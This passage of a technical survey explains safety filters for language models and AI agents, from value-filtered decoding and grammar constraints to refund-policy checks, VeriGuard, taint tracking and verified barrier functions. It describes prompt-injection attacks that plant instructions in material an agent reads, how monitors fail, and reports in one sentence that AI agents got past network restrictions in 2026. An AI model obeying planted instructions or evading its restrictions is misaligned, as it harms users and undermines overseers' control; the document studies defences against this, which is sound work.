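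The barrier rule's advantage over a plain blocklist is less clear. In the 2024 experiment, which continued a single sentence 100 times, the blocklist rejected about 210 tokens per text and two barrier settings rejected 138 and 162. With the more varied openings of 2025, the blocklist rejected 368, and barrier settings from 0.2 to 0.8 rejected between 299 and 575 with no clear pattern. The 2025 paper recommends values of γ between 0 and 1 over a blocklist, which it identifies with γ = 1. By its formula, however, the blocklist is γ = 0, and the text generated at that setting was about as positive and natural as at the settings in between.

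### Nudging the model before it goes wrong

A filter that scores only the text so far can leave the base model in the middle of a sentence with no good ending. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to detect this earlier by adapting reachability analysis, the method of working backwards from failure. Their state z is the set of activations that the language model computes for its latest token at its 20th layer. They make the model always choose its most likely token, so the rest of the reply is already determined. The safety value is

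V(zₜ) = min ℓ(z_τ) over every step τ from t to the end of the reply

Here ℓ is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text up to that step is offensive. If V is zero or less, the reply will become offensive unless something intervenes. A neural network learns to estimate V from z, and the filter adds a correction u to the activations:

u = 0 if V(z) > a, and otherwise the ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ R that makes V(z + ε) highest

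The threshold a sets how early the filter acts, and R limits the size of the correction.

This filter would adjust the model's activations rather than score "call", "spray" and "burn" separately. Suppose the model is about to write "burn" and V is −0.2. The filter might test three random corrections, which raise V to −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and apply the third. The model would then compute new probabilities from the altered activations, and "call" might become the most likely word.

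When used as a monitor, the method detected 98% of offensive replies from Llama 2 7B, but it also flagged a quarter of the inoffensive ones. Across five models, its first correct warning came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, which Karnik and Bansal estimate was 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. A chat system could use such a warning to stop before the user had read anything offensive.

The steering results depend heavily on which prompts are counted. In this table, the middle column covers only prompts that produced an offensive reply without the filter, and the last column covers all prompts.

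| Model | Offensive replies made inoffensive | Offensive share of all replies, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 85% | 8.0% → 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 9.9% → 4.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 69% | 7.5% → 3.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 54% | 3.9% → 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 1.9% → 1.7% |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. If the filter had repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive replies and changed no others, the overall share of offensive replies would have fallen to about 0.6%. The last column comes from a single training run, which may explain part of the gap, but the filter may also have made some harmless replies offensive. A competing method, SAP, repaired 40% of the same model's offensive replies and left the overall share at 2.0%. Almost any disturbance to the model may fix some offensive replies while making some harmless ones offensive.

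The same classifier supplied ℓ during training and graded these replies, so the figures don't count offensive text that it misses. Replies became somewhat less related to their prompts, and some became nonsense, such as a filtered reply that asked how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The filter ran faster than SAP and another competitor, but Karnik and Bansal give no time for the unfiltered model, so the delay the filter adds is unknown.

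They call the filter least-restrictive because it leaves a reply alone while V is above the threshold. By the robotics definition, though, it acts too early, because this V measures what the model would do without intervention, and a reply with a negative V may still have many safe endings. The filter also doesn't guarantee that a correction will work, since even the best one it finds can leave V below zero.

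### Keeping the predicted safety above a floor

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, go back to filtering tokens, but with a score that looks ahead. Their V(x) is the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the base model completes the text x by itself. *Value-filtered decoding* permits a token only if this probability stays at or above a floor c:

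P′(t) ∝ P(t) if V(x ⊕ t) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

This is the barrier rule with γ = 0 and h = V − c. The score is an improvement because it reflects how the model is likely to finish the sentence, so one that begins with "You are clumsy" can have a high V if the model usually ends it kindly.

Suppose V is 0.9 after "call", 0.6 after "spray" and 0.1 after "burn". Before the choice, V is the average of these, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

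0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65

With a floor of 0.5, the filter removes "burn", and the average rises to about 0.79. Many earlier methods instead multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the effect. This makes "burn" less likely but still possible, and it also changes the relative probabilities of the two acceptable tokens.

| Rule | "call" | "spray" | "burn" |
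|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Barrier function, γ = 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Value filter, c = 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Exponential weighting, λ = 2 | 71% | 23% | 6% |

### What the theorems promise

Einbinder and colleagues prove that if V is exact, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe reply to any prompt. This is because, as the example shows, removing tokens with a below-average V raises the average. They also prove that the chance of a safe reply stays at or above c throughout.

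The paper's definitions imply the stronger result that a filter with a perfect V would let no unsafe reply through, even with a floor of 0.1. V is always the average of its possible next values, so at least one next token must have a V at least as high as the current one. A reply that starts above the floor can therefore always continue above it, just as the robot inside its safe set can always brake. Once the reply is finished, V is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any floor above zero blocks the last token of an unsafe reply.

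A third theorem limits how often the filter interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe replies that the filter alters is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.9, the limit is about 1% with a floor of 0.1, 11% with a floor of 0.5, 44% with a floor of 0.8 and 100% with a floor of 0.9. With a perfect V, high floors would be unnecessary, because a very low floor would already give complete safety with almost no interference. The trade-off between safety and interference therefore comes from errors in the estimate of V.

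Nobody can compute V exactly, because that would require knowing how every possible continuation turns out. Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small neural network that takes the base model's activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts, each with 16 or 24 sampled replies that a language model had labelled safe or unsafe. Those labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 280 replies. The network distinguished safe replies from unsafe ones well, but its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. A predicted safety of 0.5 could easily mean a true safety of 0.35, so the safety theorems no longer apply.

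The researchers do recover the limit on interference. They take a set of safe replies from the base model and record the lowest score each one reaches. To alter at most 5% of safe replies, they set the floor so that slightly fewer than 5% of the replies in the set score below it at some point. The limit holds for any estimate of V, however poor, as long as future safe replies resemble the ones in the set. But a filter that assigned scores at random would also satisfy this guarantee without improving safety. The remaining theorem only limits unnecessary changes to safe replies, and the evidence that the filter prevents harm comes from experiments.

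### Safety gained, helpfulness lost

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on three public datasets of prompts. Without a filter, 84% of replies to prompts from one dataset, HH-RLHF, were harmless. The table shows the results as the researchers let the filter alter more of the safe replies.

| Limit on altered safe replies | Harmless | Helpful | Left unchanged | Tokens per second |
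|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 45 |

The 5% setting had no measurable benefit, although it changed about 17% of the replies. If it changed only 5% of the safe replies, most of the replies it changed must have been unsafe. It apparently identified the right replies, but its floor was so low that the model could change a few words and still produce an unsafe reply.

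The filter can also make a reply worse. When asked how to make a crack pipe, the base model warned against it and gave a safe answer. The filtered model gave a similar warning but then began to describe how to make one.

The gains came at settings that allow the filter to alter a quarter or more of all safe replies. Each intervention changes a word and the text that follows it, whereas refusing that many safe requests would be intolerable. Some of the lost helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted an answer as unhelpful if it refused a harmful request or offered a safe alternative. The filter stayed closer to the base model's replies than its competitors did, but on one dataset it balanced safety and helpfulness no better than they did.

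In use, the filter scores only the tokens it draws, not the whole vocabulary. It draws one token, and if that fails, it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it takes the one with the highest score. This happened in 4.5% of replies at the 45% setting and in 68% at the 85% setting. The filter is not fail-closed, because in these cases it sends a token it has judged unsafe. Stopping the reply instead would enforce the floor but bring back the refusals that the method is meant to avoid.

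A hard floor tolerates some error in the scores. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the filter treats the three wasp tokens correctly, because none of their true scores is that close to 0.5. An error of 0.15 could block "spray". With exponential weighting, every error changes the probabilities at least slightly. When the researchers added random noise to the scores, their filter produced more harmless replies than exponential weighting in 14 of 15 comparisons. Random errors partly cancel out over a reply, but an attacker would look for prompts that make the score too high at every step.

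### Grammar-constrained decoding

*Grammar-constrained decoding* applies the same kind of rule without estimating anything. Developers use it when another program has to read the model's output, for example as a database query or a form with fixed fields. They write a grammar that defines every valid output, and the software permits a token only if the text can still be completed validly:

P′(t) ∝ P(t) if some valid text begins with x ⊕ t, and 0 otherwise

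The safe set contains every beginning of a valid text, and a parser can check exactly whether a text belongs to it. Each text in the set is either complete or has at least one permitted next token, so the filter never runs out of options. This is forward invariance without a learned score, the closest text generation comes to the example of the robot and its wall. The only further condition is that the output must be complete by the time it reaches its length limit.

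But a grammar guarantees only the form of the output. Suppose a model is filling in the dose in milligrams on a paracetamol prescription, and the candidate tokens are "500", "5000" and "plenty". A grammar that requires a whole number blocks "plenty" but allows both numbers, even though 5,000 milligrams in one dose would be dangerous. The developers could add a maximum of 1,000 to the grammar, which would always block "5000". But whether 1,000 is safe for a particular patient depends on information the grammar doesn't contain, such as their weight, the health of their liver and what else they have taken.

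A grammar can even block the safest answer. If the model would otherwise have generated a question about a patient's weight, but the form has no field for questions, the filter forces it to write a number instead.

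## Checking what AI agents do, and recovering when an action is unsafe

A grammar can force a prescription into the right format, but it can't look up the patient's weight. A filter on an *AI agent* can do both. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending a payment or changing a booking. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and fills in its fields:

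issue_refund(order = 4417, amount = 80, card = 1881)

Suppose an online shop never refunds more than the customer paid. If an agent makes a refund call for order 4417, a program can read the amount from the call and compare it with the amount paid in the shop's database. If the agent instead writes "we'll make sure you aren't out of pocket", a filter has to work out whether this is a promise, how much it promises and for which order. Guard models make this kind of judgement, but they sometimes get it wrong.

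The timing is also easier than with streamed text, because no money moves until the software runs the call.

A filter on tool calls doesn't check the agent's messages. If it blocks a refund, the agent can still tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### One refund rule

Suppose the shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid and only to the card used for the order. The customer must confirm the amount, and a member of staff must approve anything above $100. (*Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which audits agents' records after the event, tests a similar rule about charges and refunds above $100.) For a refund of amount a on order o to card c, the rule is:

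allow only if

- the verified customer owns o
- days since delivery of o ≤ 30
- already refunded on o + a ≤ price paid for o
- c = the card used for o
- the customer has confirmed a
- a ≤ 100, or a member of staff has approved

The customer paid $120, and the shop has already refunded $50 for a missing part. The agent proposes refunding another $80. A check that compared only this refund with the price would pass it, but the filter blocks the call because refunds would total $130. The most it could allow is $70.

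The refund call supplies only the order, the amount and the card, so the filter has to get any other facts from a source the agent can't alter. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a filter that accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. If text in a document causes the agent to claim falsely that the customer has approved a refund, the filter ignores the claim. Each confirmation also works only once, so the customer has to agree again before the agent can retry a failed refund.

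The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the database has no delivery date, "Block if delivery was more than 30 days ago" lets a refund through, while "Allow only if delivery was at most 30 days ago" blocks it. The second wording is fail-closed, and it is the preferred wording in Yu and colleagues' software for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

Other parts of a policy can't be checked from data fields alone. If the shop also refunds goods that arrive damaged, deciding whether a scratched lid counts as damage takes judgment. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), Python code computes whatever can be determined from the records, a separate reviewer answers yes-or-no questions about the rest, and a logical expression combines the results. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the decision can still be wrong if the reviewer misjudges the lid.

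### GuardAgent and VeriGuard

A shop with hundreds of rules may not want to program each one by hand. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, had a language model do it. One of their test agents answers questions about intensive-care patients by querying hospital databases, and each member of staff may see only some of the data. For every request, GuardAgent works in three steps:

1. A language model takes the access rules, the user's request and the agent's proposed action, and writes a plan for checking them.
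2. The model turns the plan into Python code, using a library of ready-made functions and examples of earlier checks.
3. The computer runs the code, which allows or denies the action and lists any rules it would break.

On 316 hospital requests, GuardAgent with GPT-4 made the right decision 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4 without the code step. The code step helped much more with identifying forbidden data. GuardAgent correctly identified all of it in 97.5% of violations, against 67.9% without the code step. In one case, a nurse's request needed a diagnosis database that nurses may not use, and the model without the code step added that database to the nurse's permissions.

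Xiang and colleagues also tried putting the access rules in the hospital agent's prompt. The agent then denied about 91% of the forbidden requests but correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted ones. This strongly supports using a separate filter, at least with 2024 models.

Xiang and colleagues' second test applied six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence, to an agent that uses websites. GuardAgent with GPT-4 missed a fifth of the violations. They report that the filter had no effect on permitted tasks, but their accuracy figures for a version with Llama 3.1 imply that that version blocked 14 of 100 permitted actions.

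GuardAgent writes new code for every request, so it can make a new mistake at any time. *VeriGuard* writes the code once, before the agent goes into service. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) describe the process:

1. A language model turns the written policy into a Python function, with a list of conditions that must hold before and after the function runs.
2. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most plausible reading itself.
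3. It writes tests and repairs the function until they pass.
4. A *program verifier*, software that proves facts about other software, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

In symbols, the verifier tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. For the refund, C_pre could be that no amount is negative, and C_post could be that p returns "allow" only if the total refunded stays within the price. A test checks only particular amounts, such as 80, while the proof covers every amount.

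The proof doesn't cover whether C_post matches the shop's policy, which Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge a person has to check. It also doesn't cover the function's inputs. While the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If it reads $18 where the agent proposed $80, the verified function will approve the wrong refund. With well-defined tool calls, ordinary code could copy the number instead.

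VeriGuard made no mistakes on the hospital requests and was right on 95% to 97% of the web tasks. Miculicich and colleagues also tested it against attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will process. Attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence. None succeeded with VeriGuard or when a language model judged each action directly, but the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the language model judge.

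It is unclear how much formal verification itself contributes. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, attack success had already fallen to zero before they added this one.

### When the rules are wrong

A filter that runs code will enforce a badly translated rule exactly as written. Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model mistranslates rules, using the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task in the original τ-bench includes a database, policy rules, tools for actions such as refunds, and a simulated customer with a goal.

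The model proposed 79 rules for the airline, of which 29 couldn't have worked, and 53 for the retailer, of which 7 couldn't have worked. One retail rule required the agent to verify the customer's identity before using any tool, including the two tools that verify identity, so no customer could have been verified. An airline rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

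Simple checks caught these errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their fields. They couldn't catch a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In a third policy, for a telephone company, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

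Replaying old conversations helps only with situations that occur in them, and tests have the same limit. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), one retail agent with checks built into its tools passed all ten of its own tests but failed two-fifths of a separate set, because its own tests did not cover some branches of the policy.

With the repaired rules, the filter reduced the airline agent's policy violations from 234 of 353 data-changing calls (66.3%) to 3 of 116. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the confirmation rule, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%. Although the agent made far fewer data-changing calls with the filter, it completed its tasks at least as reliably. Each check takes microseconds because the language model is used only beforehand.

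Filtering interfered more with ordinary tasks in another set of tests, AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent works with. For a banking agent, the filter allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. This reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. For example, the filter blocks payment of a bill when the account number appears only in the bill, because an attacker could have planted that number. For a workplace messaging agent, tightening one rule stopped the 15 out of 105 attacks that had still succeeded, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, a drop large enough that a shop or bank would probably switch the filter off.

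### What one call doesn't show

Some calls are safe or unsafe only because of what happened earlier. An agent that emails a summary of a public report is doing its job. If it has also opened a confidential file, and the report contained a hidden instruction to leak it, the same tool call could be a theft. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore record which events could have influenced each action. Their rule for this case is:

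Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted material, directly or through a chain of earlier steps. HasSecret works the same way for confidential material. The filter blocks anything that depends on both kinds of material and leaves the company, so it doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction. It will also block some harmless emails, since an email can depend on a confidential file without revealing it. The guarantee holds only if the written policy reflects what the user wants and the record of events is complete.

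It also requires every action to pass through the filter. In 2026, AI agents got past network restrictions during training and testing, so designers can't assume an agent will use only the intended routes.

An agent can also break a policy by leaving out a required step. A telephone company may require its agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check the result, and none of these steps has to change a database. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the policy into a flow chart. A language model tracks each request's progress through the chart and gives the agent the next required step before every reply. On telephone-company tasks, the share that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%, compared with 20% for a filter that checked only data-changing calls. In retail, where the order of steps matters less, the share rose only from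 60% to 61%.

### After the filter says no

The agent has proposed an $80 refund, and the rule allows at most $70. The filter could respond in four ways:

- **Stop.** The filter ends the task. The shop loses nothing, but the customer doesn't get the $70 they are owed.
- **Ask again.** The filter tells the agent that only $70 remains refundable. The agent can then propose $70 and ask the customer to confirm it.
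- **Substitute a safe action.** The filter refunds $70 itself, just as the robot's filter replaced 2.0 metres per second with 1.5. But the customer agreed to $80, so nobody has agreed to this payment. Some fields have no nearest safe value either. If the card number is wrong, a similar number is no better.
- **Hand over to a person.** A member of staff can make an exception or spot a mistake in the rule. The customer has to wait, and if most flags are false, staff may start approving everything by habit.

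Miculicich and colleagues compared several versions of stopping and asking again, averaged over four kinds of attack. They didn't test substitution or handing over.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the problem and let the agent plan again | 11.9% | 62.1% |
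| Explain the problem and block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

Every task in this comparison included an attack, so ending the task looks worse here than it would in ordinary use. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. An explanation helps the agent finish its work, but without a block the agent can still take the unsafe action. Kang and colleagues' system has a similar gap. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message and gives the agent guidance, but lets the change through if the agent immediately repeats it.

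For a refund, blocking and explaining seems clearly best, because the shop can keep the money where it is while the agent tries again. But blocking can cause harm when a job is half finished. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book a better one, and the filter then blocks the new booking. The customer now has no flight, and the last seat may sell while the agent plans again. The filter should have checked whether the job could be finished safely before allowing the cancellation, just as a robot's filter should check that the robot can still stop before letting it speed up.

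### Learning which actions leave a way out

Pandya and colleagues, who object that most guardrails only refuse, built a filter called ReGuard that learns to check for a way out. It uses the safety value from reachability analysis, but its input is text:

V(z) = max_π min_{t ≥ 0} ℓ(s_t)

Here z is the language model's internal representation of the text it has received, such as a description of a road or a web page. The real situation at time t is s_t, and ℓ is the distance from failure, in metres for a car or dollars for a budget. As before, a negative V means that no way of acting, π, can still prevent failure.

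Like the racing-car filter, ReGuard learns a score Q for each proposed action a, here from

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s₊) + γ min{ ℓ(s₊), max_a′ Q(z₊, a′) }

The plus signs mark the next situation, and γ is 0.99. The small weight on the immediate margin helps the repeated calculation settle on one answer. Suppose steering straight would leave a car 6 metres from an obstacle, but the car would then end up 1 metre inside it even with the best steering. The score is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.93. ReGuard rejects the action and substitutes the one with the highest score, although the car is still 6 metres away.

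To train it, Pandya and colleagues started with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that normally scores every possible next token. They retrained it so that these scores became values of Q. In the driving test, the model scores the letters A, B and C, which stand for right, straight and left. It tries actions in a simulator, receives the resulting margin, and adjusts its scores. Training took 66 hours on one graphics processor for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

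The model could try only tokens to which the original model gave a high probability, because allowing all 128,256 tokens would probably have produced gibberish. When an answer is a whole sentence, the situation changes only after the last token, so the margin stays the same until then.

ReGuard needs only the text and the proposed action, so it can filter other language models without retraining.

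### The driving test

A simulated car travels at a constant 10 metres per second past two fixed obstacles. Every half second, the model gets a written description with exact distances and angles, and chooses a direction. The car fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the road.

In the first part of the test, each system steered the whole way, so the figures measure the fallback's own performance rather than how well a filter corrects another model.

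| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback with full knowledge of the scene | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's performance was fairly close to that of the system with full knowledge, which was trained in the same way but received the car's exact position as numbers. ReGuard did much better than far larger models without special training. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about what current models could do with more reasoning.

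ReGuard was worse at detecting actions after which its fallback could no longer prevent a failure. It flagged only 56% of these actions as unsafe and would have let the rest through. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover. This weakness means that ReGuard offers no guarantee. A Simplex filter has the same weakness if it overestimates the strength of its brakes.

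In the second part, ReGuard filtered three other language models as they drove, and it produced more safe arrivals than any competing filter. One competitor, which Pandya and colleagues modelled on Llama Guard, could only stop. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, so the car never reached the obstacle. A real car would have kept moving. The rate of safe arrivals with this filter was no higher than with no filter.

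The researchers then gave the stop-only filter a fallback that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when steering alone, but this barely helped. The monitor had learned to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash, so by the time it intervened, there was often no room left to turn.

### The shopping test

An online shopping cart holds up to ten items, which together cost more than the user's $50 budget. The model can remove at most five items before checkout, so if it wastes removals on cheap ones, it will run out of removals before the total is within budget.

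ReGuard got seven of the eight starting carts under budget. The same small model without safety training managed five, but with only eight carts, that difference could easily be luck. GPT-4o, a general model without special training, also managed seven.

The task also doesn't need a learned filter. Removing the five most expensive items leaves the lowest possible total, and a program can read the prices from the page. A one-line rule could then block checkout if the total is still above $50. The test shows that a small model can learn to plan several steps ahead from text, but a shop that wanted to enforce a budget should use the rule.

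The test also differs slightly from the problem the value function describes. A cart that starts over budget has already failed according to ℓ, the budget minus the total. But Pandya and colleagues count only the total at checkout, so the test measures whether the model can reach safety by a deadline, not whether it can stay safe throughout.

### The driving-adviser test

In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. Some drivers had no special instructions. Others would do the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so it only had to persuade the driver to steer that way.

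When the trained model gave advice at every step, ordinary drivers arrived safely 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% with the untrained version. For drivers who needed urgency, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%. Training therefore helped mainly with the second group, and the model's prompt had already stated that these drivers would listen only to urgent advice.

The researchers also had ReGuard give advice only when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. Ordinary drivers then arrived safely 64.2% of the time, up from 44.9% without any advice. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher still when ReGuard advised them at every step. Advising only on unsafe actions probably helped less because ReGuard's monitor is overconfident and the driver may need more than one warning.

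This test is the closest of the three to ordinary conversation, because the filter's words can affect the outcome only by influencing someone else's choices. But a language model instructed to respond to urgency is a poor guide to how a frightened or stubborn person would behave.

All three tests depend on a simulator that shows the result of each action. Such a simulator is easy to build for a shopping cart or a car on a flat track, where the rules are known exactly. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that for many other jobs, no existing simulator can reliably determine whether an outcome is safe. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so changing that definition could take days of retraining, whereas the shop can change its refund period from 30 days to 14 by editing one number.

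## How a filter is verified

When the shop changes its refund period to 14 days, it still has to check that the filter enforces the new rule on every call. Engineers call this *verification*, which means checking that they built the system correctly. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from *validation*, which means checking that it was the right system to build. For example, engineers could prove that the filter never approves a refund after 14 calendar days, but the filter would still enforce the wrong rule if the shop meant 14 working days.

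The table lists the main kinds of evidence, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of forward invariance | No violation at any future time | The equations describe the real machine and its worst disturbances |
| Model checking | No violation, or a limit on its probability, in any sequence of events the model allows | The finite model includes every relevant state and outcome |
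| Formal verification of a learned filter | The trained network meets the conditions for a safe set | Engineers know the equations, and the network is small enough to check |
| Statistical testing | An upper limit on the failure rate | Trials are independent, and future cases resemble them |
| Red-teaming | Certain attacks work, and certain attackers failed | Future attackers are no more skilled or persistent |
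| Trial run without blocking | How often the filter would intervene in real use | People behave the same once blocking starts |

The order reflects how many cases each kind covers when its assumptions hold. A proof whose assumptions fail can be less useful than a few hours of testing on the real machine.

### Proving that a machine stays in its safe set

For the robot and the wall, the proof takes three lines. The barrier function was h = 2s − v², where s is the distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, trace such proofs to a theorem by Mitio Nagumo from 1942. It implies that a machine can't leave the set where h is at least zero if h never falls while the machine is on the edge. Writing a for the acceleration towards the wall, h changes at the rate

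ḣ = −2v − 2va

Full braking means a = −1, which gives ḣ = −2v + 2v = 0. So if the filter brakes fully at the edge, h stays at zero until the robot stops, just short of the wall. The argument covers every speed and distance, while test drives could only sample them.

If a wet floor halves the braking strength, full braking gives ḣ = −2v + v = −v, so h falls whatever the filter does. The proof is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the robot has on a wet floor.

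Engineers can cover the wet floor by proving the result for every braking strength between 0.5 and 1. The speed limit at 8 metres then falls from 4 to about 2.8 metres per second, even on dry floors. The proof still assumes that the robot measures its distance and speed correctly. Hess and colleagues explicitly assume this in their own analysis, and also assume exact knowledge of which states are harmful.

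The filter itself also needs checking, but a second filter to check the first would need a third, and so on. Hobbs and colleagues instead propose keeping the filter's parts simple and verifying each one separately against a contract, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees. For example, the distance sensor might guarantee readings correct to within 5 centimetres. The monitor assumes this accuracy and guarantees that it will order braking in time, and the brakes guarantee a minimum deceleration. If every part meets its contract and each guarantee matches the next part's assumption, the robot stops before the wall. If engineers replace the sensor, they only have to check the new one against the old contract.

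Contracts can also expose gaps between components, such as the software fault that let text through after Anthropic's output classifier had flagged it.

Once verified, a filter can be used with many base models, because the proof doesn't depend on the base model. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. Its operators couldn't realistically verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and use a control barrier function to prevent collisions. The planning model for these robots is simple enough for the operators to work out the safe set in advance.

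### Checking every case in a finite model

Model checking, which engineers use to compute shields, gives a similar guarantee for a finite model. The software checks every state, so the delivery drone's designers don't have to think of the dangerous sequences of gusts beforehand.

The method can also limit the probability of a violation, but only over a stated period. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step. The chance of at least one failure is 0.2% over 20 steps, 63% over 10,000 steps and over 99% over 50,000. A claim that the risk is "below 1%" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it states the period. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing a period that is meaningful in practice, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

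Some requirements need rewording before a shield can enforce them. "The drone never hits a building" works as written because a finite record of a flight can show a violation. Designers can replace "the drone eventually arrives" with "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because no finite record can show that a drone will never arrive.

The guarantee doesn't cover the link between the model and the world. A shield can keep the drone out of any state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera software recognises a building. When a drone can observe only part of its situation, there may be no algorithm that can compute the best policy. Designers can sometimes still compute a cautious shield that forbids more than it needs to.

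### Proving things about a neural network

When the barrier function h is itself a trained neural network, its designers can't assume that training produced a valid one. They have to prove two statements:

for every state x outside the permitted region, h(x) < 0

for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0, max_u ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first condition is that the network never classifies a forbidden state as safe. The second is that in every state it classifies as safe, the motors can produce an action that satisfies the barrier inequality.

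One approach uses a solver, a program that searches for a state that breaks either statement. If it finds one, the designers can add that state to the training data and try again. If it proves that none exists, the network is valid. But the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, avoid the exact search by dividing the possible states into small regions and calculating simple upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the equations of motion in each. Suppose the left side of the second statement is never below 0.1 in some region, but the bounds place it between −0.2 and 0.9. Because the lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the statement holds there. The software then splits the region in two, which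 tightens the bounds, and repeats this until every lower bound is at least zero. The result then covers every state in the region, including the infinitely many that tests would not check.

If the software runs out of time, the network may still be valid, since loose bounds can keep the software from proving a true result. Vertovec and colleagues report that their method handles larger networks than solvers do. The number of state variables remains a bottleneck, as it was for reachability analysis.

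The method needs the machine's equations of motion, and the equations it uses don't include disturbances, so the proof doesn't cover a gust of wind. Most methods for learned barrier functions also assume complete knowledge of the machine, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026).

A similar proof isn't possible for the filter that kept a robot arm from spilling sweets, because that filter uses a learned world model instead of equations. A proof for a chat filter fails at the first statement, which requires an exact definition of the forbidden region, because nobody can write one for "harmful advice".

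### When engineers can check every input

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can run it on all of them and don't need a proof. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and an error could lead a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft.

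Their *Safety Net* is a table of corrections for the network's known mistakes. The researchers ran the network on every point of the original table and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. During flight, the software checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks got at least 97% of the points right, so the correction table stayed small. The combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and over ten times less for vertical ones.

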